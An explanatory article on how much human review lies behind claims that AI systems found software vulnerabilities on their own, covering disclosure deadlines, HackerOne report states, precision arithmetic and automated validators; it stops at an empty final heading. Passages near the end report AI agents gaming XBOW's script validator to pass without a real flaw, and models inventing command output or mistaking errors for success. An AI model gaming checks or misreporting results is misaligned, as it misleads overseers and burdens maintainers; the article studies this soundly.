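# Human review behind claims that AI found software vulnerabilities on its own

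## How a suspected flaw becomes an accepted vulnerability report

XBOW builds an AI system that tests the security of websites. In *The Road to Top 1*, the company described the findings that took it to the top of a US bug-hunting leaderboard as "fully automated", and said in the same sentence that its security team had reviewed them before submission. Both statements can be true, because finding a flaw is only the first of several steps, and people can do a good deal of work in the later ones.

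### What counts as a vulnerability, and who receives reports of one

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, also require that exploiting the weakness does harm by exposing data, letting someone alter data or making a system unavailable.

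The same definition refers to breaking a security policy, "explicit or implicit", so whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends partly on what the software is supposed to withstand. CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and other open-source infrastructure projects, gives the example of a program that only an administrator can run. Finding that the program's user can do things reserved for administrators reveals nothing new, because that user is already an administrator. CNCF therefore advises projects to publish a threat model, a document that sets out which attacks matter to them and which commonly reported behaviours they do not consider vulnerabilities.

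Finders send their reports to three main kinds of recipient. A bug bounty programme pays for valid reports. HackerOne, the platform on which XBOW competed, hosts such programmes for many companies. A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) tells outsiders which systems they may test, how they may test them, and where to send reports, but usually pays nothing. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide by five cybersecurity bodies from four countries, recommends that a VDP also promise not to sue people who test in good faith. An open-source project may have only a security contact, typically an email address or a private web form. The project's maintainers read the reports, decide what is a bug, and merge the fixes. Many do this in their spare time.

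### One flaw, followed from start to finish

In an invented example, an AI system reads the source code of a library that opens image files. It flags a function that reserves memory based on the image width given in the file, apparently without checking that the width agrees with the data that follow. Anything the system flags as a possible vulnerability is called a *candidate* until a person has looked at it. This candidate may well be wrong, since another function might check the width earlier.

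The next step is a *proof of concept*, an input or procedure that triggers the flaw to show that it exists. In the invented example, it would be an image file with a false width that makes the library write past the end of its memory when someone opens the file. The proof has to run against the real software. CNCF complains of AI-written proofs that copy code out of a project and attack the copy, and of others that are only unit tests. In the example, a test that passes a bad width directly to the suspect function would prove little if the real software always checks the width before calling that function.

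Somebody then has to decide whether the finding is real, new, in scope and serious, which is called *triage*. When people on the finder's side do this before sending anything, it is called *pre-submission review*. CNCF asks that a person review the finding, the proof and any proposed fix before submission, and that nobody automate the filing. The *report* is what the finder sends. *Direct disclosure* means sending a finding to a maintainer without an independent human check first.

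The recipient then asks the same questions about the report. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes how one software company does this. Staff review the validation done by HackerOne's analysts, try to reproduce the problem in a separate test environment, and check whether to close the report because it is out of scope, describes an intended feature or duplicates an earlier report. If the report passes these checks, they score its severity, open an internal ticket and mark the report as triaged. A report that GitLab accepts has therefore passed two human checks since the finder submitted it, and possibly another before that.

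Then the maintainer writes and releases a fix, but this does not yet protect users. If a photo app bundles the image library, its makers must adopt the new version and ship an update, and users must install it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, called the delay before the app's makers adopt the fix the "upstream patch gap".

The last step is to get a public identifier. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign CVE numbers. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a maintainer can also publish a security advisory, which has its own number and may carry a CVE number too. Two of the program's rules complicate the use of CVE counts to measure success. If one fault occurs only when another does, the two should count as one vulnerability, so several candidates can end up with a single CVE number. The organisations that assign numbers also include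 vulnerability researchers and bounty platforms, not just software makers. The program generally gives the first chance to assign a number to the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the maker, but a CVE number does not by itself prove that the maintainer agreed.

### Disclosure deadlines

Finders normally follow *coordinated disclosure*, in which they report the flaw privately to the maintainer and allow a fixed time for a fix before publishing the details. The usual period has been 90 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems' demonstrated abilities in vulnerability research. The CVE Program does not require a particular period, so finders set their own.

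Those periods are shrinking. From 2021 Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule: a vendor had 90 days to produce a fix, and if it did, the details stayed private for another 30 days while users installed it. The team dropped the rule on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days give only a false sense of secrecy. The team was also finding several vulnerabilities a week in targets that used to yield a few a year, and case-by-case negotiation with vendors was becoming unmanageable. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reported that Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not it has been patched. The window will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire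 (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

Three days after Project Zero's change, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut in the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the new limits apply in 2027 and were set because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. A 90-day wait made sense when rediscovery was rare. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year. They also found that the time from report to fix has not changed noticeably so far. Unless maintainers speed up, shorter deadlines will mean more flaws are published before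 a fix exists.

"Disclosed" is ambiguous, because a finder who has disclosed a thousand vulnerabilities may have told the public about them or only the maintainers.

### What HackerOne's labels say about a flaw

Every report on HackerOne has a state, and public claims about AI bug hunters are often counts of reports in each state. The definitions below come from HackerOne's *Report States*, and the points come from its *Reputation*. The last column is an interpretation.

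| State | Meaning | Points | Is the flaw real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Nobody has validated it yet | none yet | Unknown |
| Pending program review | HackerOne's analysts validated it; the customer has yet to decide | none yet | Probably, but not settled |
| Triaged | Validated and passed on for repair | +7 | Yes, with rare reversals |
| Resolved | The flaw is fixed | keeps the +7 | Yes |
| Duplicate | Already reported or known, or covered by the same fix | +2, 0 or −5 | As real as the original |
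| Informative | Valid information that requires no action | 0 | The label does not settle it |
| Not applicable | No valid, reproducible issue and no security effect shown | −5 | Presumably not |

Only "triaged" and "resolved" amount to a recipient's statement that the flaw is real. (A rarer state, "retesting", does too: it means that a fix for a valid bug is awaiting confirmation.)

A "duplicate" report repeats one that somebody else filed first. It describes a real flaw if the earlier report was resolved, but not if that report was marked "not applicable". A count of duplicates therefore mixes real flaws with invalid reports.

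"Informative" is the hardest label to interpret because it can cover both a real weakness in a system the company chose to exclude and a claim that nobody could reproduce. Programmes use it for reports outside their scope, issues they have already made public and risks they have decided to accept, and some of these flaws are real. HackerOne also closes a report as informative when it has been waiting more than 30 days for information the programme requested.

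Finders can also withdraw a report until the programme marks it as triaged. They lose no points for withdrawing it as not applicable, but would lose five if the programme rejected it.

### What a leaderboard rank measures

Long before AI tools were writing bad reports, HackerOne introduced points, which it calls reputation, to discourage them. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, as edited in December 2015, put the average share of valid reports on the platform at 19%, with some programmes as low as 6%.

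A hacker starts with 100 points and gains or loses more as the table shows. Each bounty adds a bonus based on how the payment compares with that programme's own average. The bonus is 50 points if the payment is at least one standard deviation above the mean, 25 if it is above the mean by less than that, 15 if it is no more than one standard deviation below the mean, and 10 if it is lower. (A programme's first ten bounties earn 10 points each until HackerOne recalculates.) Suppose one company pays $500 on average, with a standard deviation of $300, and another pays $5,000, with a standard deviation of $3,000. An $800 bounty from the first then earns more points (50) than a $4,000 bounty from the second (15).

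According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, the main leaderboard ranks people by reputation, with separate views for bounty programmes, VDPs and both together. In the combined view, a hundred valid but minor reports to VDPs can earn 700 points and no money, while twelve valid reports with top-tier bounties earn 684 points. Severity affects the total mainly through the size of the bounty, and HackerOne keeps a separate ranking for reputation from high- and critical-severity findings. The country rankings include only hackers who have chosen to list their country. Google's *0x0A Leaderboard* instead ranks bug hunters by total reward.

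Because reputation is a sum, a hacker can make up for invalid reports by submitting more valid ones. Bounties aside, a hacker with 100 resolved reports and 100 rejected as not applicable gains 200 points, while one with 25 resolved and none rejected gains 175. The first ranks higher, although half of that hacker's reports were invalid. HackerOne also measures *Signal*, which its *Expanding Reputation* defines as the average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7. The first hacker's Signal is 1 and the second's is 7. After receiving more than 30 reports in a single month, Node.js, an open-source project that takes reports through HackerOne, began to require a Signal of at least 1 from established reporters, which the first hacker would just meet.

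HackerOne's leaderboard has also changed since XBOW's result, a US rank that HackerOne co-founder Prins described as "measured by reputation" in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*. In August 2025 HackerOne began to separate individuals from what *Hacking in the Age of AI* calls AI-powered collectives. The leaderboard now shows individuals by default and companies in a separate view, according to *Researcher Business Accounts*. AI agents have no separate registration. A company that runs one has a business account, and a human owner is responsible for everything the account does.

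### Three percentages from one campaign

Suppose an AI system produces 100 candidates. People on the finder's side review all of them, reject 40 and send the other 60 to the recipients, who accept 45.

The *discard share* is the share of reviewed candidates that the reviewers rejected, here 40%. *Precision* is the share of findings that are real. It is 45% (45 out of 100) before pre-submission review and 75% (45 out of 60) after it. A press release could accurately use either figure, so readers learn little from the number unless they know whether it was measured before or after review.

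Both precision figures also depend on the assumption that every finding that wasn't accepted was a *false positive*, meaning not a real vulnerability. This often understates precision. If 9 of the 15 reports that recipients rejected were duplicates of real flaws, then 54 of the 60 were real, and precision after review rises to 90%. Reviewers may also have discarded real flaws, perhaps because they looked trivial, so the 45% is a minimum.

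If the system instead produces 1,000 candidates and people have time to review only 100, the discard share is still 40%, because it counts only reviewed candidates. Nobody knows how many of the other 900 are real. The 100 are a guide to the rest only if the reviewers picked them at random, but reviewers have good reason to start with whatever looks most serious.

Or suppose that people review all 1,000, reject 940 and send 60. The recipients see the same 60 reports as before and accept the same 45. They can't tell from the reports whether the system is right nearly half the time or about one time in twenty, because the reviewers have already removed the less accurate system's extra errors.

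### The flaws that nobody found

Precision concerns what a system reports. *Recall* is the share of all existing flaws that the system finds, and nobody can measure it for real software because the total number of flaws is unknown. A system that found 45 vulnerabilities in the image library would have found 90% of them if the library contains 50, but less than 1% if it contains 5,000. The public record would look the same in both cases. Lbath and colleagues chose precision as their measure of correctness because people can check each result that a system delivers, but don't know what it missed.

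Benchmarks avoid the problem by using planted flaws. For the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers injected vulnerabilities into open-source projects so they could count how many each system missed. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one a programmer left by accident, so a system's score on planted flaws is an imperfect guide to how well it finds accidental ones. Testing a system on old versions of a program with known vulnerabilities has a similar weakness, because it includes only flaws that somebody has already managed to find.

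Years of earlier searching do not reveal the total number of flaws either. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe bugs that had survived a decade or more in widely used code were several times as frequent in 2026 as before. Experts and automated tools had already searched much of that code. One could try to estimate how many flaws remain from the overlap between two separate searches, much as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging a catch and counting the tagged fish in the next one. The simple version of that method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Some software flaws are much easier to find than others, and two AI systems with similar training will tend to find the same easy ones, so the estimate would be too low.

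## Where people work between the AI's finding and the report

When people review an AI's findings before submitting them, the precision of the submitted reports is partly due to the reviewers. How much they contributed depends on what they did with each finding, and "a human reviewed it" can mean anything from a quick glance to days of debugging.

### Discarding, repairing and presenting

In the image-library example, *discarding* would mean that an engineer throws out the candidate after noticing that another function already checks the width. *Repairing* would mean building an image file that triggers a real flaw when the AI system failed to produce one, so that a maintainer can act on the finding. *Presenting* would mean only shortening the text and pasting it into the maintainer's web form, because the system had already produced the file, traced the cause and rated the severity correctly.

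Discarding a finding, repairing its proof and writing it up differ in what the maintainer would have received if the engineer had not done the work. If the engineer had not discarded a false finding, the maintainer would have received a false report. An unrepaired finding would have arrived as a suspicion with no proof, and the maintainer might well have closed it. If the engineer had only skipped the write-up, the maintainer would have received the same flaw and the same proof in a report that was less well written.

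Some systems file reports by themselves, while others wait for an engineer's approval and send nothing if the engineer is away. In that case, it is useful to ask what the system would have sent if somebody had approved everything.

If people only discard findings, the company can truthfully say that the system found and proved every flaw on the final list by itself, however many bad findings it also produced. But the company can't credit the system with the list's precision. If people repair findings, some flaws are on the list only because of them, so it is false to say that the system found and proved every flaw by itself.

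### Seven stages to check

People can do any of this work at seven stages. The table gives a typical example of each kind.

| Stage | Discarding | Repairing | Presenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and reading scope rules | Drop a finding in an excluded system | Supply a missing build or redirect a stuck search | State which version the system tested |
| Removing duplicates | Drop a flaw that somebody has already reported | Show that a similar-looking flaw is new | Link related reports |
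| Reproducing the flaw | Drop a candidate that nobody can trigger | Build or fix the proof of concept | Package a working proof with instructions |
| Judging reachability and the threat model | Drop a crash that no attacker can cause | Find the route from an attacker's input to the flaw | Explain a route the system already found |
| Rating severity | Drop a flaw too minor to report | Correct the rating | Enter the rating in the recipient's form |
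| Writing the report | Drop a finding whose explanation falls apart | Correct the stated cause | Edit and format |
| Answering the recipient's questions | Withdraw the report | Supply missing evidence | Pass on the system's answer |

Choosing targets can matter a good deal, but accounts of a campaign can easily leave it out because it happens before any finding exists. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the security firm's work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and attributes good results to the right prompt, scope and number of outcomes per run. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026), from the security firm Quarkslab, describes a system that found flaws in the remote-desktop software FreeRDP that an attacker could chain together to run code on another machine. A researcher validated the findings but also guided the process. Without that guidance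 the system might have searched somewhere less useful, and comparing candidate findings with final reports would not reveal the difference.

Teams that receive vulnerability reports can do some of this work in advance by writing documents for the AI to use. Chrome Security, the team that protects Google's browser, for example, has published a file that researchers can give to their AI agents to make relevant findings more likely.

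Removing duplicates is the easiest of these jobs to automate, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Even simple AI tools do well at comparing a new report with the open ones, especially if they match the affected lines of code. But a finder outside the project usually can't see reports that other people have filed privately, so some duplicates will get through whether a person or an AI checks for them.

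Checking whether candidate vulnerabilities are reproducible and reachable can remove a large share of them. CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* reports that AI models generated thousands of potential vulnerabilities in the security company's early tests, and that most proved theoretical, unreachable or impossible to reproduce. How much of the reproduction was human work depends on who wrote the proof, who set up the software it ran against, and who ran it. Rerunning a working proof only confirms the AI's finding, but an engineer who has to rewrite the input before anything crashes has repaired the finding.

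A flaw is *reachable* if an attacker can get harmful data to the faulty code in real use. Models now make some of these judgements themselves. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes an OpenAI security model searching zlib, a widely used compression library. The model found a real crash, but only a program that used zlib in an extraordinarily unlikely way could trigger it, so the model logged it as unreachable and moved on. Engineers still influenced that decision. Instead of judging each crash, they had included strict rules about what counted as a reportable finding in the goal they gave the model. Trail of Bits warned that without such rules, an agent will generate "mountains of noise with high confidence".

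Threat models are harder, because they depend on what each project promises its users. One maintainer quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* said that other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". A person who corrects that mistake may reclassify a "critical vulnerability" as an ordinary bug or decide not to report it.

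Severity ratings have a similar problem. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless someone gives them explicit guidance. A count of critical flaws therefore means little unless readers know who rated them.

A person who writes the report is mostly presenting the AI's finding, unless the system has misunderstood the cause of the flaw. Answering the programme's questions about the report is easy to overlook because it happens after submission. If nobody replies, a programme on HackerOne can close the report as informative even when the flaw is real. A person who replies with a better proof has repaired the finding, not just presented it.

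Few organisations publish how long this work takes. Google has given a figure for the reports it receives. *Stronger with every update* (2026) puts the time historically needed to triage one Chrome security report at 5 to 30 minutes or more. At 5 to 30 minutes each, a thousand candidates would take one person between 83 and 500 hours, or roughly two to twelve working weeks.

### Review that a rule requires

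Sometimes people review findings because the recipient asks for it, as CNCF does. In those cases, a reviewer's presence doesn't show whether the system needed human review.

A company that says only that it reviewed findings to comply with a policy hasn't shown how much its system needed the review. If reviewers pass 98 of 100 candidates without changes, the system hardly needed it. If they reject 60, the system needed it badly and would have needed it even without the policy.

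A log of what the reviewers changed or rejected, or a run without human review, could settle how much the reviewers contributed. Google has come close to such a run with Big Sleep.

### Big Sleep: from a guided search to automatic filing

Big Sleep, a vulnerability-hunting agent built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, made its first real-world discovery in 2024, in the database engine SQLite. Project Zero's account describes the work people did before the search began. They picked SQLite because a team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had found a less serious flaw there. They collected recent changes to its code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and adjusted the prompt so that the agent saw each change along with its description. They then asked the agent to look for related flaws that the changes had not fixed, and gave it a build of SQLite with extra debugging checks.

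The agent did most of the work in the next step. Its first test failed because the build lacked an extension, so it found another way to reach the suspect code and eventually wrote a one-line database query that crashed the program. The team called the agent's summary "almost ready to report".

But the crash came from a debugging check that release versions of SQLite don't contain, and the summary, as published, doesn't go beyond that check. The team's own analysis found that in a release build, the same query could make the program write outside its allotted memory and corrupt a pointer, which probably made the flaw exploitable. This was a repair at the severity stage, because without it SQLite's developers would have received a real bug with a working proof but a weaker explanation of why it mattered. The account describes one "successful run" and doesn't give the number of unsuccessful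 ones.

Human intelligence-gathering also helped find another SQLite flaw in 2025, which attackers already knew about and were about to use. Google Cloud credited the discovery to Big Sleep and Google's threat intelligence group together.

TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* reported that in August 2025 Google announced the first batch of 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, in open-source software such as the media tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick. Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra, quoted by Dataconomy, said a human expert was in the loop before reporting to ensure high-quality, actionable reports, but the agent had found and reproduced each vulnerability "without human intervention".

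If this is accurate, nobody built the missing proofs, which would have been an important kind of repair. The statement leaves open who chose the targets, checked for duplicates, rated severity and wrote the final text. It also covers only the 20 flaws that Google reported, and doesn't include how many other candidates, if any, the expert rejected or how long the review took. Samra gave quality as the reason for the review, rather than a recipient's rule.

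Big Sleep's public tracker wouldn't show candidates that the expert rejected, because it covers only vulnerabilities that were reported. Under the policy that Willis announced in 2025, Google would publish the recipient, the product and the filing date within about a week of each report.

By 2026 Google was running Big Sleep differently. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) describes a daily run on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. The agent reviews new code changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system, does some basic sorting of the crashes and files the bugs in Chrome's tracker. Groß mentions no human check before filing.

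From April to September 2026 this produced 441 reports, of which 95 were classed as vulnerabilities. Groß counted 45 of those 95 (47%, or 10% of all reports) as actionable, meaning that they weren't duplicates or intended behaviour and that developers had made at least one fix that referred to them.

Neither figure measures Big Sleep's precision. Many of the reports outside the vulnerability class described legitimate faults with little effect on security, such as a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that didn't yet work properly. Some of the excluded vulnerability reports may have been duplicates of real flaws. Such losses aren't unique to AI either. Fuzzilli, a conventional *fuzzer* (a program that finds bugs by generating huge numbers of test inputs), reports through the same system, and only 37 of its 178 vulnerability reports were actionable. In one case ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli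 report and closed it later the same day with no developer involved. The report was probably a duplicate that the software had missed because the crash looked slightly different.

The V8 record is the closest available evidence of what Big Sleep sends when nobody reviews its findings first, but it can't be applied to the 20 flaws of 2025, which came from other software and an earlier version of the system. Google also both finds and receives the V8 bugs, so a bad report takes up its own developers' time, whereas a volunteer maintainer of FFmpeg has not agreed to handle unreviewed reports.

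### Patch the Planet: engineers between the model and the maintainer

OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet in June 2026 to find and fix flaws in open-source software. People take part at nearly every stage. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), each engagement starts with a consultation about what the project's maintainers need. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits valued the chance to explain what earlier security reviews had covered and which code had received less attention. Engineers then set the objectives and refine the prompts.

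The models do much of the searching and some of the filtering. In one pipeline, software takes old CVEs, extracts the pattern behind each flaw and looks for similar mistakes in other code. AI judges then filter out likely false positives and duplicates, and engineers manually confirm the strongest remaining candidates.

Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before submitting it. They reproduced the evidence, compared the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, removed duplicates and reassessed severity. They also wrote patches, which goes beyond reporting altogether. (In some cases the maintainers wrote the fixes: those of aiohttp, a Python networking library, produced and merged all eight of theirs within hours.)

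OpenAI said this review was needed because of the models' "high volume of false positives" and did not cite any platform's rules. If the models had filed everything without the engineers' review, maintainers would have received those false positives, probably with inflated severity ratings. Trail of Bits concluded after the first week that finding bugs is no longer an advantage. The demanding work is confirming them, rating their severity correctly, writing acceptable patches and coordinating disclosure.

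PyCA, a group that maintains cryptography software for Python, had done part of the triage before the programme began, because it had already written security documentation. Trail of Bits reported that this documentation was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives among the candidates.

OpenAI's announcement also covers findings from Daybreak, its wider security effort, where the division of labour between people and the model varies. In the Linux kernel, the model flagged hundreds of potential issues and automatically generated 32 proofs of concept, 24 of which were exploits that gave an ordinary user greater privileges. In FreeBSD, another operating system, OpenAI researchers "confirmed 34 vulnerabilities and produced 7" proofs of concept. It is unclear whether the researchers wrote those seven themselves or had a model write them, so a reader can't tell whether they repaired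 the findings or only confirmed them.

The programme's public numbers count only what remained after human review. In the first week it produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects, but some of the changes were new features, tests or other improvements, so the total isn't a count of vulnerabilities. By early November, Trail of Bits' published tally had reached 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Neither the tally nor either partner's announcement says how many candidates engineers rejected.

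They don't publish review hours either, but a very rough estimate is possible. Trail of Bits offers each selected project one engineer for a week. If all 72 codebases had received exactly one 40-hour week, the engineers would have had about 1.4 hours per reported issue for searching, rejecting bad candidates, checking the issue and writing patches. The true figure is probably higher, since the first week alone involved dozens of engineers.

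### Mandiant's harness: experts at both ends

Mandiant is Google's security consulting and incident-response business. Its Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness passes source code through a series of AI agents, each with a narrow job. Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes where Mandiant's consultants take part in the process.

First, agents read the code and draft a threat model, which describes what the program does and which parts an attacker can reach. A consultant must approve the threat model before the analysis continues. An unchecked error could spread to every later step. For example, the agents might treat an administrator's legitimate powers as a security hole.

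Other agents then look for places where data enters the program and propose ways to attack it. Mandiant has them brainstorm with little checking of their own ideas. To keep the volume down, a consultant sets a confidence threshold. Because the software applies the threshold, the candidates it removes don't count towards the discard share.

Several more agents assess each surviving hypothesis, and a final agent classes it as confirmed, disproven or rejected, so a "confirmed" hypothesis has been confirmed only by software. Consultants then try to reproduce the attack on running software, partly to find out whether some other protection blocks it, and discard findings that fail. They combine the remaining AI-generated findings with their own analysis and prepare them for disclosure. The description is too general to tell whether this last step means only presenting the findings or substantially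 correcting them.

The consultants' expertise also shapes the steps they don't take part in, because Mandiant has turned it into rules for particular programming languages, frameworks and kinds of vulnerability, which the agents follow. As in Patch the Planet, the operator chose to have people review the findings, and Mandiant encourages others who build such systems to validate theirs manually too.

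In ten months the harness generated "tens of thousands of findings" and led to 12 CVEs, with about a dozen more flaws still in disclosure. Dividing the CVEs by the findings would be misleading, because Mandiant runs the harness on clients' private code, where a flaw would not normally get a CVE number. It is also unclear whether "findings" means the agents' first hypotheses or only those that passed the automatic checks.

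In a Mandiant investigation into stolen source code, the harness found over 100 "true-positive critical vulnerabilities" in two days. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* described these as verified. Mandiant doesn't say how many findings its consultants rejected, or whether the two days include the consultants' work.

The unreported review time could be considerable. At Chrome's old pace of 5 to 30 minutes each, checking 100 findings would take 8 to 50 hours, which a small team could manage in two days. Checking 10,000 would take 830 to 5,000 hours. Reproducing an attack often takes longer than reading a report, so the actual totals could be higher.

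Mandiant may already have measured how well the harness performs without this final review. It tests each major release on specially written programs with planted flaws. AI graders sort the harness's output into real vulnerabilities, false positives and duplicates, and a human expert checks their decisions. Mandiant describes the procedure in detail but doesn't publish the scores.

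## What software can check without a person

Companies such as Mandiant have people check findings by hand partly because even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when real flaws are rare. XBOW researcher Dolan-Gavitt explained this using the example of a medical test in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and the test is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

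The same arithmetic applies to code. Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw could be, and 10 of them contain one. A detector that catches 99% of real flaws and wrongly flags 1% of the other places will raise about 10 true alarms (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and 100 false ones (9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9). Only about 9% of its alarms would be real (9.9 ÷ 109.8). Catching every real flaw would barely change that share. To reach 90%, the detector could raise only about one false alarm, or one for roughly every 9,000 safe places.

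If a second check had the same error rates as the first detector but made independent mistakes, it would narrow the 110 alarms to about 10 real flaws and one false alarm. But if both checks use a language model to read the same code, a misleading passage may well cause the same error in both.

Letting the model run commands doesn't solve the problem by itself. Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that seemed to have read a server's password file but had read its own machine's file instead, because of a quoting mistake in its command. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested AI agents on a practice network built around Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's users and computers. Without extra checks, the models produced seven to nine false positives per run. In 38% of these, the model had invented the output of a command;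 in 34%, it had mistaken an error message for success; and in 28%, it had assumed a login worked because it looked right. When several models voted on each finding and ordinary software tested the evidence, precision was between 90% and 97%.

### Injected scripts

A *validator* is software that tests a candidate automatically, for example by running the attack and checking its effect. XBOW's validators contain no AI. The model must supply a particular kind of evidence, which ordinary code checks. If an agent reports that it can insert commands into a site's database, the validator can require two web requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five. It then sends both and times the replies. The agent writes the requests to suit the site, and the validator passes or rejects them on timing alone.

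In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's script in another visitor's browser. To check a claimed case, XBOW's validator takes a web address from the agent and opens it in a headless browser, one without a visible window. It then checks that a pop-up appears with the expected message and comes from the target site. A pass should prove that opening the link runs the attacker's script on that site.

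Dolan-Gavitt described three ways the model passed this test without finding a flaw. The validator accepted addresses beginning with "javascript:", which make the browser run a script with no website involved. Its developers had also switched off the browser rule that keeps one site's scripts away from another site's pages, and the model used this to rewrite the browser's history. To help agents get past web firewalls, the developers had allowed a message in the browser's console to count instead of a pop-up. The model exploited that too.

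Developers can close each of these gaps once they know about it. Unlike the medical test, a validator has no fixed error rate, because an AI agent may keep trying until something passes. Even a validator with no gaps would accept a report that a programming site runs visitors' scripts, when the site does so on purpose and on pages that hold nothing worth stealing.

### Planted secrets

Planted secrets are harder to cheat. The tester puts a long random string somewhere an attacker shouldn't be able to read, such as a file outside the folders that a web server publishes. Nobody could guess the string, so an agent that returns it must have gained access to it somehow.

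In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to attacks that do more than read files. To test whether an attacker can run code, their software creates a small script on the target machine that, when run, saves a secret to a particular file. The software accepts the proof only if the secret appears in that file. To test for a login bypass, it puts a proxy in front of the protected pages, and the proxy returns the secret if a request gets through without a login.

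In a scan of 50 widely used open-source projects, Antiproof flagged 17,574 candidates and produced 510 proofs that passed such tests. The remaining candidates may still be real, since a failed attempt shows only that one attack didn't work. The team had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE numbers when it published.

People still do some of the checking in this system, but earlier. Shakevsky and colleagues manually review each test and each environment it runs in, and can then reuse them for many candidates. Mistakes in the environment matter a good deal. Dolan-Gavitt warned that if testers leave a program's default password unchanged, agents will get many passes just by logging in as the administrator.

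A pass proves that the agent reached the secret, but not that the software was supposed to prevent that. Many web apps for home storage devices let users read any file on the device, so an agent can fetch the secret by using the app as intended. Shakevsky and colleagues acknowledge that their system, too, may report attacks outside a project's threat model.

The problem is worse for *business-logic* flaws, which let somebody do something the software's own rules should forbid, such as approving their own expenses. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes automatic checks for these flaws. Each check needs a specification of who is acting, what they are acting on, which permission applies and what effect would break the rule. The benchmark's builders could write these specifications because they started from known flaws, each with a working attack and a repaired version to compare. With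 a new flaw, somebody first has to work out what the rules are. XBOW found an authorisation flaw in Redmine, a project-management system, after people had planted the secrets by hand.

### Memory errors

A memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer adds checks to a special build of a program and stops the program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. In the image-library example, the validator would open the file with the false width and look for the detector's error message.

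Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the company's early experiments, in which models only read code, produced too many false positives to be practical at scale. Systems that could write and run their own tests produced far fewer. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, said memory errors are especially easy to validate because "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't". A limited number of false positives still got through.

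A pass on an automated check proves that one input made one build of the program misuse memory, but the fault may be in the test. To search a library for bugs, an AI system writes a small program that calls the library's functions. If that program calls them in ways the library doesn't allow, it can cause a crash that no correctly written software would cause.

Systems that write programs to test software libraries often mistake other crashes for library bugs. *FuzzAgent* (2026) compared four such systems, counting only the crashes that each still classified as library bugs after its own filtering. Three earlier systems were wrong about 84 of 89, 315 of 316 and 435 of 439 crashes. FuzzAgent, which examines the program's memory at the moment of the crash and looks up the rules that apply, was wrong about 26 of 128. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*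 (2025) found a similar problem in another system, which produced 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes, many of them because the test program called functions at the wrong time or with invalid values.

A crash can also be unrelated to the flaw it supposedly proves. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) reran proofs from research on using AI to reproduce publicly known vulnerabilities. One proof, for a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, crashed both the vulnerable version and the repaired one, because it passed an empty value directly to a function instead of sending the malformed message that triggers the flaw.

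Of 30 proofs that Chen tested against supposedly repaired versions, 20 still gave the same signal. Some of those versions didn't contain the repair, so 20 overstates the number of bad proofs. The method is good, but a finder can't use it on a new flaw until somebody has written a patch. Finders can at least check whether a harmless input gives the same signal, as it did in 7 of the 19 cases where Chen tried this.

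Even a real memory error may be of little use to an attacker. Antiproof produced 180 proofs that crashed a modified copy of the FreeBSD operating system, but only three that demonstrated an attack.

### What "zero false positives" can mean

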